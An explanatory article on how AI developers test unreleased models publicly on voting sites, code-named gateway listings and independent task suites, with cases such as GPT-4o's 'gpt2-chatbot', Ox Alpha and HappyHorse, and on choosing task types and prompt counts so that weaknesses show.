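# Testing unreleased AI models in public comparisons with their rivals

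## What public comparison testing is

In public comparison testing, a company shows its AI model to people outside the company, alongside models from rival companies, before releasing it. Developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now do this often. Most frontier models are large language models, which write an answer or a piece of code in response to a user's typed request (a prompt).

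A developer can measure some qualities of a model with an answer key. For others, such as whether an explanation is clear or a web page looks good, people have to compare outputs and choose the one they prefer, and the developer's own staff may not share the tastes of the product's users. Public testing lets the developer learn what members of the public prefer before release, but it also lets them, and any rivals who take part, see what the model can do.

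The voting site Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, defines a model as unreleased if its weights are not open and the public cannot use it through an API or service. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of it. An API lets other people's software send requests to the model. A model therefore counts as released if any paying subscriber can use it, but not if only a few dozen invited firms are trying it out. The policy had the same definition on 30 April 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied it.

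The testing takes place in public comparison environments, which are services or tests run by someone other than the developer. Each compares models from several companies using the same users or tasks, and the operator can publish the results. There are three kinds. On a voting site, visitors choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On a gateway for programmers, a model appears under a code name and people use it for their ordinary work. Some independent groups test models on a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule.

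### Blind voting on Arena

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer, and then the site reveals the names. This comparison is called a battle. Visitors can also pick a model by name and talk to it, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from people who could not see the names count. Arena uses those votes to compute a rating for each model, a number that predicts how often the model would beat another, and publishes the ratings as a leaderboard.

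Researchers from LMSYS, a research collective, and from the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. By spring 2024 it had gathered over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models, and that March LMSYS (2024) set out rules for testing models before release. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and became known as LMArena. It announced its present name, Arena, in a post on 28 January 2026, explaining that it had dropped the "LM" because people had long used the site for more than language models. At the time, Arena claimed more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

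In 2024 the project relied on gifts of money and computing credits, which LMSYS described as having no strings attached. It has since become a company, which LMArena says raised $100 million in seed funding, and it now sells evaluations to AI developers. Companies on the leaderboard can therefore also be its customers, which is a reason to check Arena's claims about its methods against the data it releases.

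An early pre-release test on the site drew wide attention at the end of April 2024, when a model labelled "gpt2-chatbot" appeared without explanation. It was plainly far better than GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. One user asked it for the game Snake and got working code at the first attempt, while another compared its drawing of a unicorn with one by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* collected these reports and noted that the way the model split up text pointed to OpenAI.

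LMSYS soon took the model down. The following week two models replaced it, "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", according to ZDNET's *Is this mystery chatbot really GPT-4.5 in disguise?*. Visitors could no longer select the models and encountered them only by chance, in battles. On 8 May, Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, pointed out that the error message the site returned after too many requests included details of OpenAI's own platform, which revealed that the models were OpenAI's. Five days later William Fedus of OpenAI confirmed that "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" was a version of GPT-4o, which the company had just announced. He added that GPT-4o had reached the highest score on record at the site, according to Creative Collaboration's *Before launching, GPT-4o broke records on chatbot leaderboard under a secret name* (2024).

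The code name did not hide the developer well. Outsiders had guessed who it was within days and had good evidence before the launch. The rating, however, stayed secret until OpenAI revealed it when it had a product to announce.

### Arena's procedure for an unreleased model

The site's policy of 8 September 2025, still in force that December, has four steps (LMArena, 2025). Arena first adds the model under an anonymous label unique to that model. It then collects votes until the rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, or until the developer withdraws the model. Once there are enough votes, it reports the results privately to the developer. Finally, it removes the model from the site.

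The same policy requires at least one of the two models in every battle to be publicly available. A developer with several unreleased variants (versions of a model it is still choosing between) therefore can't test them against each other and can compare them only by how each does against released models. Arena also reserves at least 20 percent of battles for pairs of released models, so unreleased models can appear in at most 80 percent.

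If the developer releases the model, its score can go on the leaderboard under its real name; otherwise, the score stays private. Arena marks a published score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model since its release. Before it added this mark, Arena listed such a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those cast under its code name during testing. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* announced a change to this policy in reply to critics of companies that test many variants in private and publish one score.

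A developer can withdraw a model from testing only before its release. Once the model is public, Arena's 2026 policies rule out pausing the testing or ending it early, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. A company that suspects its model will do badly therefore has a reason to test it under a code name before release.

The rules have grown more detailed with each revision:

- **Spring 2024.** LMSYS set no minimum number of votes. It promised the developer the rating and a sample of up to 20 percent of the votes.
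- **Mid-2025.** LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* was the first version to state openly that every developer may test several variants before release, within the limits of the system.
- **September 2025.** The minimum of 1,000 votes and the preliminary mark were in the text by this date. In place of the 20 percent sample, Arena now wrote more loosely of sharing "conversation data" with developers.
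- **April 2026.** Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) offered a second, open route for a model that is about to come out.

On the open route, the developer publicly announces the early access and lets anyone talk to the model on Arena. It confirms in writing that this is the model it intends to release, promises general release within two weeks of the score, and keeps the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. In return, Arena posts the score on the leaderboard immediately, marked as preliminary. If the developer misses the deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

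The current policy keeps the same four steps for anonymous testing, but Arena has tightened its rules on which models may appear on the leaderboard. They must now be "first-party", meaning that they come from the developer itself, and generally available to the public worldwide. A developer using the open route must likewise promise a worldwide release. Arena has also dropped a clause that allowed the developer of a public model to choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

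### Code-named listings for programmers

OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through a single connection, passing each request to the model the programmer has picked. It also offers stealth models, which are unreleased models listed under a code name, with their developer undisclosed. OpenRouter added the first, Quasar Alpha, in April 2025. In its announcement, *“Stealth” model* (2025), the company warned that it would log every prompt and answer for itself and the developer to study.

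One recent example is Ox Alpha, a model for coding and long, multi-step jobs that appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. It could take in about a million tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, offered it from the same day and advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. Access on OpenRouter was free until 24 August. As of 23 August, no company had acknowledged building the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). OpenRouter said the provider had chosen to remain anonymous during the preview and that OpenRouter only routed requests to it, tbreak reported. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, called the model "very impressive", though he had an interest in OpenRouter because Stripe was in the process of buying it.

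On a gateway, users see one answer at a time and don't have to vote. Programmers compare the new model with the one they used previously, on their own code. This makes the comparison realistic, but the results are hard to combine because everyone sets different tasks. Ox Alpha's listing also doesn't fit neatly with Arena's definition. Anyone could use the model through a public API, so, read literally, the definition would count it as already released, but OpenRouter treated it as a preview.

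### Task suites run by independent groups

Artificial Analysis is a firm that tests AI models and publishes their scores. Its Intelligence Index currently combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and the firm commits to running every model under identical conditions. Some developers let the firm test their models before launch. Google did so in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Artificial Analysis published the results on 19 February in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026).

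The model took first place overall, four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and led six of the ten tests then in the index. The other scores are more useful for finding weaknesses. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic, multi-step office work, it had gained over 100 points on its predecessor but still trailed four models from three rival companies. The firm also measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know an answer. That rate had fallen sharply, from 88 to 50 percent, but was still high.

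*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the firm early access to GPT-5.5 at all five reasoning effort settings. Anthropic worked with the firm on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and that model also came first on the index. The Decoder put the model's rate of wrong guesses at 50 percent. In both cases where a wrong-guess rate is known, the public could read about a specific fault alongside the news that the model had come first.

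ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, goes further in limiting what developers can do with its tests. Its tests are puzzles that people can also solve, and it tries to use the same procedure for humans and models. It tests frontier models on unpublished tasks and requires developers to keep no data from them. Under the policy heading "Not a Development Tool," it tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement. When it tests an unreleased model, it publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, and no sponsor can delay publication further. Because the deadline depends on the release, it does not require ARC Prize to publish the score of a model that the developer shelves.

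### How internal testing differs

Internal testing is any testing of a model that uses people and tasks the developer chooses. It commonly includes standard tests with known answers, checks that a new version still does what the old one did, hired raters who compare answers, specialists who try to provoke harmful output, and employees who use the model in their daily work. Much of this testing helps companies choose between variants, which Arena says they do behind "their own closed doors".

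| Setting | Who writes the prompts | Who judges | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Staff, contractors, authors of standard tests | Staff, hired raters, automatic scoring | The developer, which decides what to publish |
| Blind voting | Any visitor | The visitor who wrote the prompt | The developer; the public if the model comes out |
| Code-named listing | Programmers at work | The same programmers, informally | The developer, from logs and comments; the public, from what users post |
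| Task suite | The testing group or outside researchers | A fixed rule, sometimes with an AI model as grader | The testing group, then the public |

LMArena has argued for testing with visitors to its site because prompts and users there change constantly, whereas internal tests use repeatable conditions. About 70 percent of each month's prompts are fresh, and the company concludes that no model can prepare for them. That conclusion is too strong, since about 30 percent are not fresh. The company also overlooks the value of repeatability. A developer that runs the same thousand prompts on two variants of a model can attribute a difference in the answers to the change it made, if it repeats the runs often enough to rule out chance. With new prompts from new people, it needs many votes to detect the same difference.

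Private trials with invited customers fall in between. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes a customer who tested the model early on complex legal work and found that it told documents apart from existing records as a sharp lawyer would. The customer supplied the tasks and judged the results. But OpenAI chose whose remarks to print, and the customer compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, rather than a rival's.

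## Deciding whether to show an unreleased model to outsiders

A developer can keep testing a model in private, so it needs a reason to let outsiders use it before launch. That reason depends partly on how much time is left. A month before launch, the developer can still change the model in response to what it learns. With only a few days left, it can change very little, and the test mostly brings it attention.

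Arena offers two routes for unreleased models, one anonymous and one open. On the anonymous route, a developer can withdraw a model, change it and submit it again. On the open route, if the developer fixed a fault that visitors had found, the model would lose its place on the Arena leaderboard until it was retested. The open route therefore suits a developer that has finished its work and wants an early score.

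Companies seldom explain publicly why they showed a particular unreleased model to outsiders. Most published explanations come from the platforms or from journalists. The platforms themselves benefit from these tests. LMArena has said its visitors come for "the best and newest AI models", so unreleased models help attract them.

### Reasons that platforms give

Alex Atallah, a co-founder of OpenRouter, said the developer of Quasar Alpha, the first stealth model on his service, was hidden because people judge a product partly by who makes it. He and the developer wanted to see how people would use and rate the model without knowing its maker, according to Lian Ran's GeekPark (极客公园) article on well-known companies' anonymous public tests, *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). Lian explains that some users give a famous company's model several more chances after a bad answer, while others dislike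 a company so much that they never try its model. Users who don't know the developer have to judge the model by whether its code works and whether it finishes the job.

A code name matters more on a gateway than on a voting site. Programmers on OpenRouter pick a model from a list, so a company's name would affect who tries it. Votes on Arena are already blind, so a code name can't make them fairer and only stops visitors from learning afterwards whose model it was.

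Users may also guess who made an unnamed model and judge it against that company's other models. In March 2026 a stealth model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and some users took it for the next model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* quotes one user who disagreed but still compared it with DeepSeek's models, saying that even the older V3 was much better. GeekPark reports that Xiaomi later said Hunter Alpha was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro.

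Another reason is that outsiders write prompts the developer's staff would not have thought of. OpenRouter's *Stealth model Quasar Alpha* (2025) asked users for comments "to help our partner improve the model". OpenRouter also wanted to use its logs to find where the model could improve. Arena gives much the same reason for passing conversations to developers, which it does after using software to remove personal and sensitive data.

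LMArena has also claimed that its visitors include experts whom a developer could not hire through the firms that supply paid raters. These visitors are unpaid and ask about their own problems, so they know what they wanted and can tell when a fluent answer misses the point. Hired raters often have to guess, because they are judging answers to other people's questions. The visitors may still differ a good deal from the product's eventual buyers.

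Developers also use outsiders to choose between variants of a model. Two variants may do equally well on tests with answer keys but differ in the length or friendliness of their answers. LMArena says code-named tests help companies to "experiment and learn about what to release publicly", for example by showing which phrasing people find more helpful, which code they prefer and which tone feels more human. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper critical of the site, objected that a few favoured companies could test many variants and release only the best, which affects how far anyone can trust a published score.

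### Reasons that commentators suggest

Lian gives further reasons but cites no developer for them. One is that a company about to launch a service needs to know whether it will keep working when many people use it at once, and a free preview brings in real users at peak hours with long inputs and long jobs. This is plausible, but the users reach the model through someone else's gateway, and faults in the gateway can look like faults in the model. One researcher who tested Ox Alpha could not tell whether the gateway or the model had caused the errors he met. The developer has its own server records, so it is better placed to find out.

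GeekPark also suggests that records from the free period help a company decide whom to sell to, what to charge and which abilities to work on next. Free use can show who wants a model and what they want it for, but it is much weaker evidence about price, because people use more of something when it is free. Quasar Alpha was also free, and for several days programmers put more tokens through it than through any other model on OpenRouter, according to *Quasar Alpha*, a post by the coding-tool company Kilo. Those figures don't measure how many programmers would have paid to keep using it.

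The argument about publicity is stronger. Many programmers outside China have heard of Chinese AI companies without using their models. Lian thinks they are more likely to try a free, anonymous model than one under an unfamiliar company's name, and that guessing its origin gives them something to talk about. The article concludes that anonymity is itself a form of marketing in the right venue. Several Chinese companies have released models anonymously in 2026. Pony Alpha, in February, was an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5, and Elephant Alpha, in April, came from Ant Group. But OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have also put anonymous models on OpenRouter, and programmers already knew those companies well, so a lack of recognition can't be the whole explanation.

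NDTV adds that anonymity protects a company's reputation, since the company can fix a model's faults before putting its name to it. Hindustan Times suggests that companies may be gauging the response to new services and that hiding their role gives them more freedom to experiment. Neither outlet cites a developer. Both reasons depend on a company being able to drop a poor model without anyone finding out whose it was, but users have been good at identifying the companies behind anonymous models.

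### HappyHorse

In early April 2026, a video model called HappyHorse 1.0 appeared on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis's video arena without a named maker. As on Arena, visitors choose between two responses to the same prompt, in this case videos, without knowing which models made them. HappyHorse took first place for videos made from text, moving Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, to second.

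People in China's AI and investment circles began to guess who had built the model. Many guessed Alibaba, and the company's shares rose by as much as 8 percent on Wednesday 8 April, according to *Alibaba claims viral happy horse AI model in latest breakthrough* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. That Friday, Alibaba said the model was its own. Lv and Chen reported in *China's Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Mysterious New AI Video Model HappyHorse*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that it came from Alibaba Token Hub, a business group the company had set up only the month before. Token Hub said that the model was still in testing and that an API would follow. Neither report gives a reason from Alibaba for the anonymity.

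The votes did contain information about the model's weaknesses. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* rates silent videos separately from videos with sound. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives ratings for videos that start from a still image and reports results from Arena, which runs its own blind video votes. The ratings below come from different weeks, and each leaderboard has its own scale, so only ratings in the same row can be compared.

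| Leaderboard | Videos made from | HappyHorse 1.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Text, without sound | 1,357 | 1,273 |
| Artificial Analysis | Text, with sound | 1,211 | 1,211 |
| Artificial Analysis | An image, with sound | 1,168 | 1,182 |
| Arena (preliminary) | Text | 1,444 | 1,460 |
| Arena (preliminary) | An image | 1,444 | 1,454 |

HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points in silent videos made from text. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means viewers would choose HappyHorse about 62 times in 100. With sound, the two models were level after 6,857 votes on HappyHorse. The most likely explanation is that HappyHorse's sound was weaker than its pictures, at least compared with Seedance's. A developer could act on that, but it would have to find out for itself what was wrong, because the votes don't show whether viewers disliked the voices, the music or the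 way lips moved out of time with the words.

Alibaba could have learned this without hiding its name, since a model listed openly as Alibaba's would have faced the same blind vote. Anonymity made people curious about the model. Alibaba's earlier video models, sold under the name Wan, had ranked no higher than about 20 places below it, and a new Wan model had come out that same month. An unknown model in first place was a better story than another model from Alibaba, and investors responded to it before the company had confirmed anything or had an API to sell.

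This was possible because Artificial Analysis published the rating of a model that was still in testing and had no named developer. Arena would have kept the rating private until release. A private result would be just as useful to a developer that only wants to find faults, but it would bring no publicity.

The next version, HappyHorse 1.1, doesn't show how much Alibaba learned from the votes. Alibaba released it on 22 June with better motion, visual quality and sound, more consistent subjects throughout a video, and closer adherence to the prompt, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils HappyHorse 1.1 video generation model, launches global AI filmmaking competition* (2026). The improvement in sound would fit with the votes having guided the work, but Alibaba also improved almost everything else that a viewer might notice. Testers in Alibaba's own beta could also have told it about the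 sound directly.

### What exposure can cost

The developer's identity often leaks. Within days of Quasar Alpha's appearance, Kilo had collected technical evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The model labelled its requests to outside tools in OpenAI's format and accepted a "name" field in messages, which only OpenAI and xAI supported. Outsiders had traced GPT-4o's code-named versions to OpenAI in a similar way a year earlier. heise's *Happy Horse* passed on a media report that named Alibaba as the developer of HappyHorse while the model's makers were still anonymous. A developer can remove some technical traces, such as by rewriting error messages, but it can't easily change how a finished model splits up text.

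How much a leak matters depends on why the developer wanted secrecy. Votes in blind battles remain as fair as before, but gateway users who have read the rumours now judge the model with its brand in mind. If the company is publicly listed, investors may also trade on a guess, which could be wrong.

Rivals can use a public preview too. On a gateway, a competitor's engineers can send the unreleased model the same prompts they use on their own product, and learn before the launch where it is ahead and where it fails. They can also save its answers as examples for training their own model. On Arena they would have to wait for the model to come up by chance. Companies don't announce that they do this, so it's hard to know how common it is. But volunteers have worked out a lot about unnamed models in a few days, and a rival's engineers could do at least as well. Where a leaderboard is public,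 rivals don't even need access to the model. ByteDance could see as easily as Alibaba that HappyHorse lost its advantage when the videos had sound.

An unfinished model may also produce harmful output that then becomes public. This can happen quickly with video. Soon after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China, someone used it to make a clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Six Hollywood studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material and stop users from making clips based on it. When ByteDance later added the model to its video editor, CapCut, it included new safeguards, such as a block on input images that show real faces. Seedance was a released model with a known owner, so the studios could complain to ByteDance directly. Someone harmed by a stealth model can complain only to the platform. Even if the developer withdraws the model, people will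 still have the outputs they saved.

The result can also mislead the developer. In April, HappyHorse led Seedance by a clear margin on Artificial Analysis for making silent videos from text. On Arena, where people also voted blind, Seedance was slightly ahead. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that Arena's figures were preliminary, but the two sites also have different visitors and prompts, so both results may be accurate for the people who voted. A developer that assumes either result shows what the public prefers could put its effort into the wrong thing.

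Early results from programmers can be less reliable, because they often rest on very few tasks. In one test that circulated among users, Ox Alpha passed about eight out of ten software tasks, but a larger retest put it at around 63 percent. The people who try a stealth model in its first week are also unusual, because they have time to spare and code they don't mind a stranger reading. GeekPark cites a developer on Reddit who said that companies can hardly evaluate such models seriously, because their code and business data are subject to compliance rules and the model may be gone before they get approval. An AI company that plans to sell mainly to businesses would therefore get feedback mostly from people who aren't its intended customers.

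### When closed outside testers are the better choice

In closed testing, the developer gives the model to a few named people or organisations under an agreement that can specify what they may do with it and who will see the results. These testers can be customers, researchers or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which examines the risks of advanced AI. They don't work for the developer, so they can find things that its staff would miss.

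A developer can let a few customers test the model privately, under an agreement that names the developer and limits what happens to their text. A law firm can then try the model on a client's confidential contract, which it can't do when it doesn't know who will store the text. The firm can also spend weeks on the test and explain its complaints, whereas a visitor to a voting site usually leaves only a vote. A few customers are enough to find a serious fault in a particular kind of work, although they can't show how common the fault is among users in general.

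Closed testing is also the right choice for finding out whether a model could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks. Most voters comparing two answers could not tell a working attack from a convincing description of one, and those who could might include people who want to use it. Specialists can instead give the model a practice network to attack and record how far it gets.

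Outside testers may need a version of the model that the public should never have, one without the filters that developers usually add to block dangerous requests. A tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do if someone got past the filters. Specialists can measure that ability with the filters off, then turn them on to measure how much work it takes to get round them. The developer needs both results because weak filters matter much more when the model behind them is dangerous.

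These tests should come before any public preview. If specialists find that the model is dangerous, the developer can strengthen the filters or withhold the model. If the model has already run on a gateway for a week, thousands of people may have used it before the danger was found. A model that passes can then go to a voting site, where people can judge its style.

Closed tests carry risks too. If the practice network is connected to the internet, a model that can operate a computer may attack other people's machines. Testers have to check what the test computers can reach before they start, and be able to stop the model while it runs. Closed tests also give the public less assurance, because a developer can choose friendly testers and, unless the agreement prevents it, keep a bad result to itself. Outsiders should give more weight to a closed test if the testers had the right to publish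 from the beginning.

### Matching the venue to the question

A developer can often answer its question with less exposure than it first planned. If it needs to know which of two tones people prefer, it can use battles instead of offering unlimited access on a gateway. It doesn't need outsiders to find out whether a single change fixed a single fault.

| Kind of model | Question to be answered | Suitable venue |
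|---|---|---|
| Early version with known faults | Did the latest change fix the fault? | Internal testing on repeated prompts |
| Chat model with several variants | Which style of answer do people prefer? | Anonymous battles on Arena, with private results |
| Image or video model | Do viewers prefer its output to rivals', and in which categories? | Blind voting that rates each category separately |
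| Coding model close to release | Does it cope with real projects and long jobs? | Code-named listing on a gateway |
| Model for law, finance or other confidential work | Does it make serious mistakes on customers' own documents? | Invited customers under contract |
| Model that might help with cyberattacks or weapons | What could it do without its filters, and how well do they hold? | Closed specialist testers, before any public preview |
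| Finished model awaiting launch | How does it compare with rivals on the same tasks? | Early access for an independent group with a task suite |
| Finished model from a little-known company | Will people try it? | Public preview, with the developer named or unnamed |

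## Choosing task types so that weaknesses show

A single rating for all videos would have hidden that HappyHorse lost its lead over Seedance when the videos had sound. Language models do far more kinds of work than video models, so a single score can hide much more. A developer looking for weaknesses has to choose the task types (classes of work such as coding, translation or questions about long documents) before it collects any votes or scores, and then keep the results for each type separate. This is difficult to do well. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, a newsletter article on testing AI models, that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for building meaningful tests.

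### How the mix of tasks decides the average

A model's overall win rate against a rival can change with the mix of tasks, even if neither model changes. For example, model A might win 60 percent of its coding battles against model B and 40 percent of its writing battles. If half the battles are about coding and half about writing, A wins 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 percent overall, and the two models look equal. If 70 percent are about coding, A wins 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 percent and looks better. If only 30 percent are, A wins 46 percent and looks worse.

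In all three cases A loses three writing battles out of five, and its developer needs to know that. A's overall score can even rise while its writing gets worse. Suppose a new version of A wins 65 percent of coding battles but only 37 percent of writing battles. If 70 percent of the battles are coding and the rest are writing, its overall score rises from 54 to almost 57 percent, and anyone who reads only that number will think the model has improved at both.

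On a voting site, the mix of tasks depends on who visits and what they choose to ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes that Arena collected on 53 models between April and July 2025. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned programming and software. Nobody set that share, and it probably doesn't match the work of any particular company's customers.

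### Rankings that changed with the task

To find out how much the mix matters, Jung and colleagues had a language model describe the subject of every prompt in a short phrase. They used software to group similar descriptions into 400 clusters, then sorted the clusters into 53 categories, partly by hand. For each category, they ranked the models by win rate and measured the correlation between that ranking and the overall one. The correlation equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is near 0 when they are unrelated.

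The overall ranking was a good guide to how models performed in some categories. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but 0.70 for front-end web development and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the votes reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a model from a Chinese company, came 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

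With so many models and categories, luck will produce a few odd results. But MiniMax-M1's win rate in mathematics differed from its win rate elsewhere by more than eight standard errors, which is too large a gap to be luck. A company choosing a model for data processing from the overall leaderboard would probably have passed over the models that voters liked best for that work.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) splits the same collection of votes by language. The votes cover 116 languages and 52 models. In separate rankings for each language family, the top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4 fell to last place in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

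The size of these shifts is doubtful for any one model. Moondra and colleagues kept any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes among 52 models gives each model about two battles. With so few battles, a model can easily drop 14 places. Still, language probably matters, because splitting the votes by language separated the models more sharply than splitting them at random.

A test that doesn't depend on votes gives better evidence about languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating text through sequences of languages and back. In languages with little written material to train on, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 75.4 and the next best model 43.7, a gap that testing only in widely used languages would not have revealed.

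Moondra and colleagues found that splitting prompts by Arena's ten task labels, such as "creativity" and "specificity", made much less difference than splitting them by language. This seems to conflict with the findings of Jung and colleagues, who divided the prompts differently. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) points out that Arena often gives one prompt several labels. For example, a request for a clever Python function could count as code, creativity and specificity. Categories that share many prompts will tend to produce similar rankings.

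Task length can also change how models rank. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks into four lengths by how long a person would need, with 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length. Ten open-weight models tried each task three times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for the four strongest models, with a plain average of the four lengths added.

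| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 2 hours or more | Average of all four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 66.7 | 82.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 79.8 | 87.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

GLM-4.5 Air came first on short tasks, but by too little for the order to be meaningful. On the longest tasks it was 13 to 16 points behind the other three, a gap that chance would not easily explain with 99 tasks at each length. Averaged across all lengths, the gap was only about 5 points. Test suites usually contain only short tasks because they are cheap to run, and such a suite would have shown no gap.

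### Listing the task types

The first step is to list what users will ask for. A developer with an earlier model on the market can start from records of that model's use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for this. Researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The sample then contains ordinary requests in roughly their true proportions, including some that nobody at the company would have thought to write.

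Records have gaps, however. OpenAI's sample left out business accounts, requests that arrived through its API, and conversations with attached files. Even a large test based on it would contain no questions about an uploaded contract. A developer should write down which users and features its records exclude and add task types for them by hand. It should also add task types for anything the new model can do that the old one couldn't, because no earlier user will have asked for it.

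Each prompt should go into only one type, or the results for different types will partly repeat each other. Language and length work better as divisions within a type than as types of their own. In the suite by Khanal and colleagues, the average score, with partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks. A developer that tested only long documents and short coding jobs would have covered both subjects and both lengths but missed long software tasks, where models did worst.

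The next step is to add task types that are rare in the records but where mistakes can do serious harm. Few people ask a chatbot to work out a drug dose or clear old files from a company server, but one mistake there can do more damage than many dull poems. These types will barely appear in the test if the developer chooses tasks in proportion to how often people request them.

The comparison should also include tasks where users don't notice mistakes, because users won't complain about them. Someone who asks for a translation into a language they can't read, for example, has no way to judge it. Users can also miss arithmetic mistakes inside a longer answer. Jung and colleagues found that voters voted wrongly on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

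### How many prompts each type needs

Once the list exists, the developer has to decide how many prompts to put in each type. If a failure happens on a fraction p of the prompts in some type, one such prompt avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the developer tries n prompts and they are independent of each other, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

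1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of prompts in one of 20 task types and never fails in the other 19. The developer doesn't know which type is affected, so it runs 60 prompts in each, or 1,200 in all. It then has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of seeing the failure at least once. If it had left out the affected type, it would have had no chance of seeing the failure, however many prompts it ran in the other 19.

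Even in the first case, the average would barely show the weakness. The developer would expect three failures in 1,200 prompts, an overall success rate of 99.75 percent. It would notice the pattern only if it saw that all three failures came from the same task type.

Visitors to a public site fall between these extremes, since they may submit prompts of the affected type, but not often. If 1 percent of their prompts are of that type, 1,200 prompts will include about 12 of them, and the chance of seeing the weakness at least once is 45 percent. The developer would need about 6,000 visitor prompts to raise that chance to 95 percent, which it can reach with 60 prompts chosen to be of the affected type.

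Rarer failures take many more prompts to find. The number of prompts needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure at least once is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate.

| Failure rate within the type | Chance of a sighting in 60 prompts | Chance of a sighting in 500 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 99% | 299 |
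| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 5% | About 30,000 |

Only prompts on which the failure could occur count here. The table also helps interpret a test that found no failures. After 500 prompts without a failure, a developer can be fairly sure that the failure rate for that task type is below about 1 in 170, but can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The minimum number of prompts for a task type should depend on how much harm a failure would do. Sixty prompts each might be enough for 17 ordinary types, while three types with more harmful errors get 300 each, for a total of 1,920. The minimum of 60 is for spotting failures, not for ranking models, since a win rate from 60 battles has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

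The prompts have to differ in more than wording. Among the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", with small changes of wording. A model that handles one of these will probably handle the rest, so together they reveal little more about its weaknesses than a single prompt would. Developers who use a language model to write variations on a few examples can create the same problem.

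A test can also run fewer tasks than planned without anyone noticing. In a trial run, Khanal and colleagues used free access to some of the models, and the daily allowance ran out after the short tasks and before the long ones. This made the models' success rates look up to 15 percent higher than they would have been over the full range of tasks. Anyone running a suite should check how many tasks of each type the model finished, and record a task that never started as missing rather than leave it out of the count.

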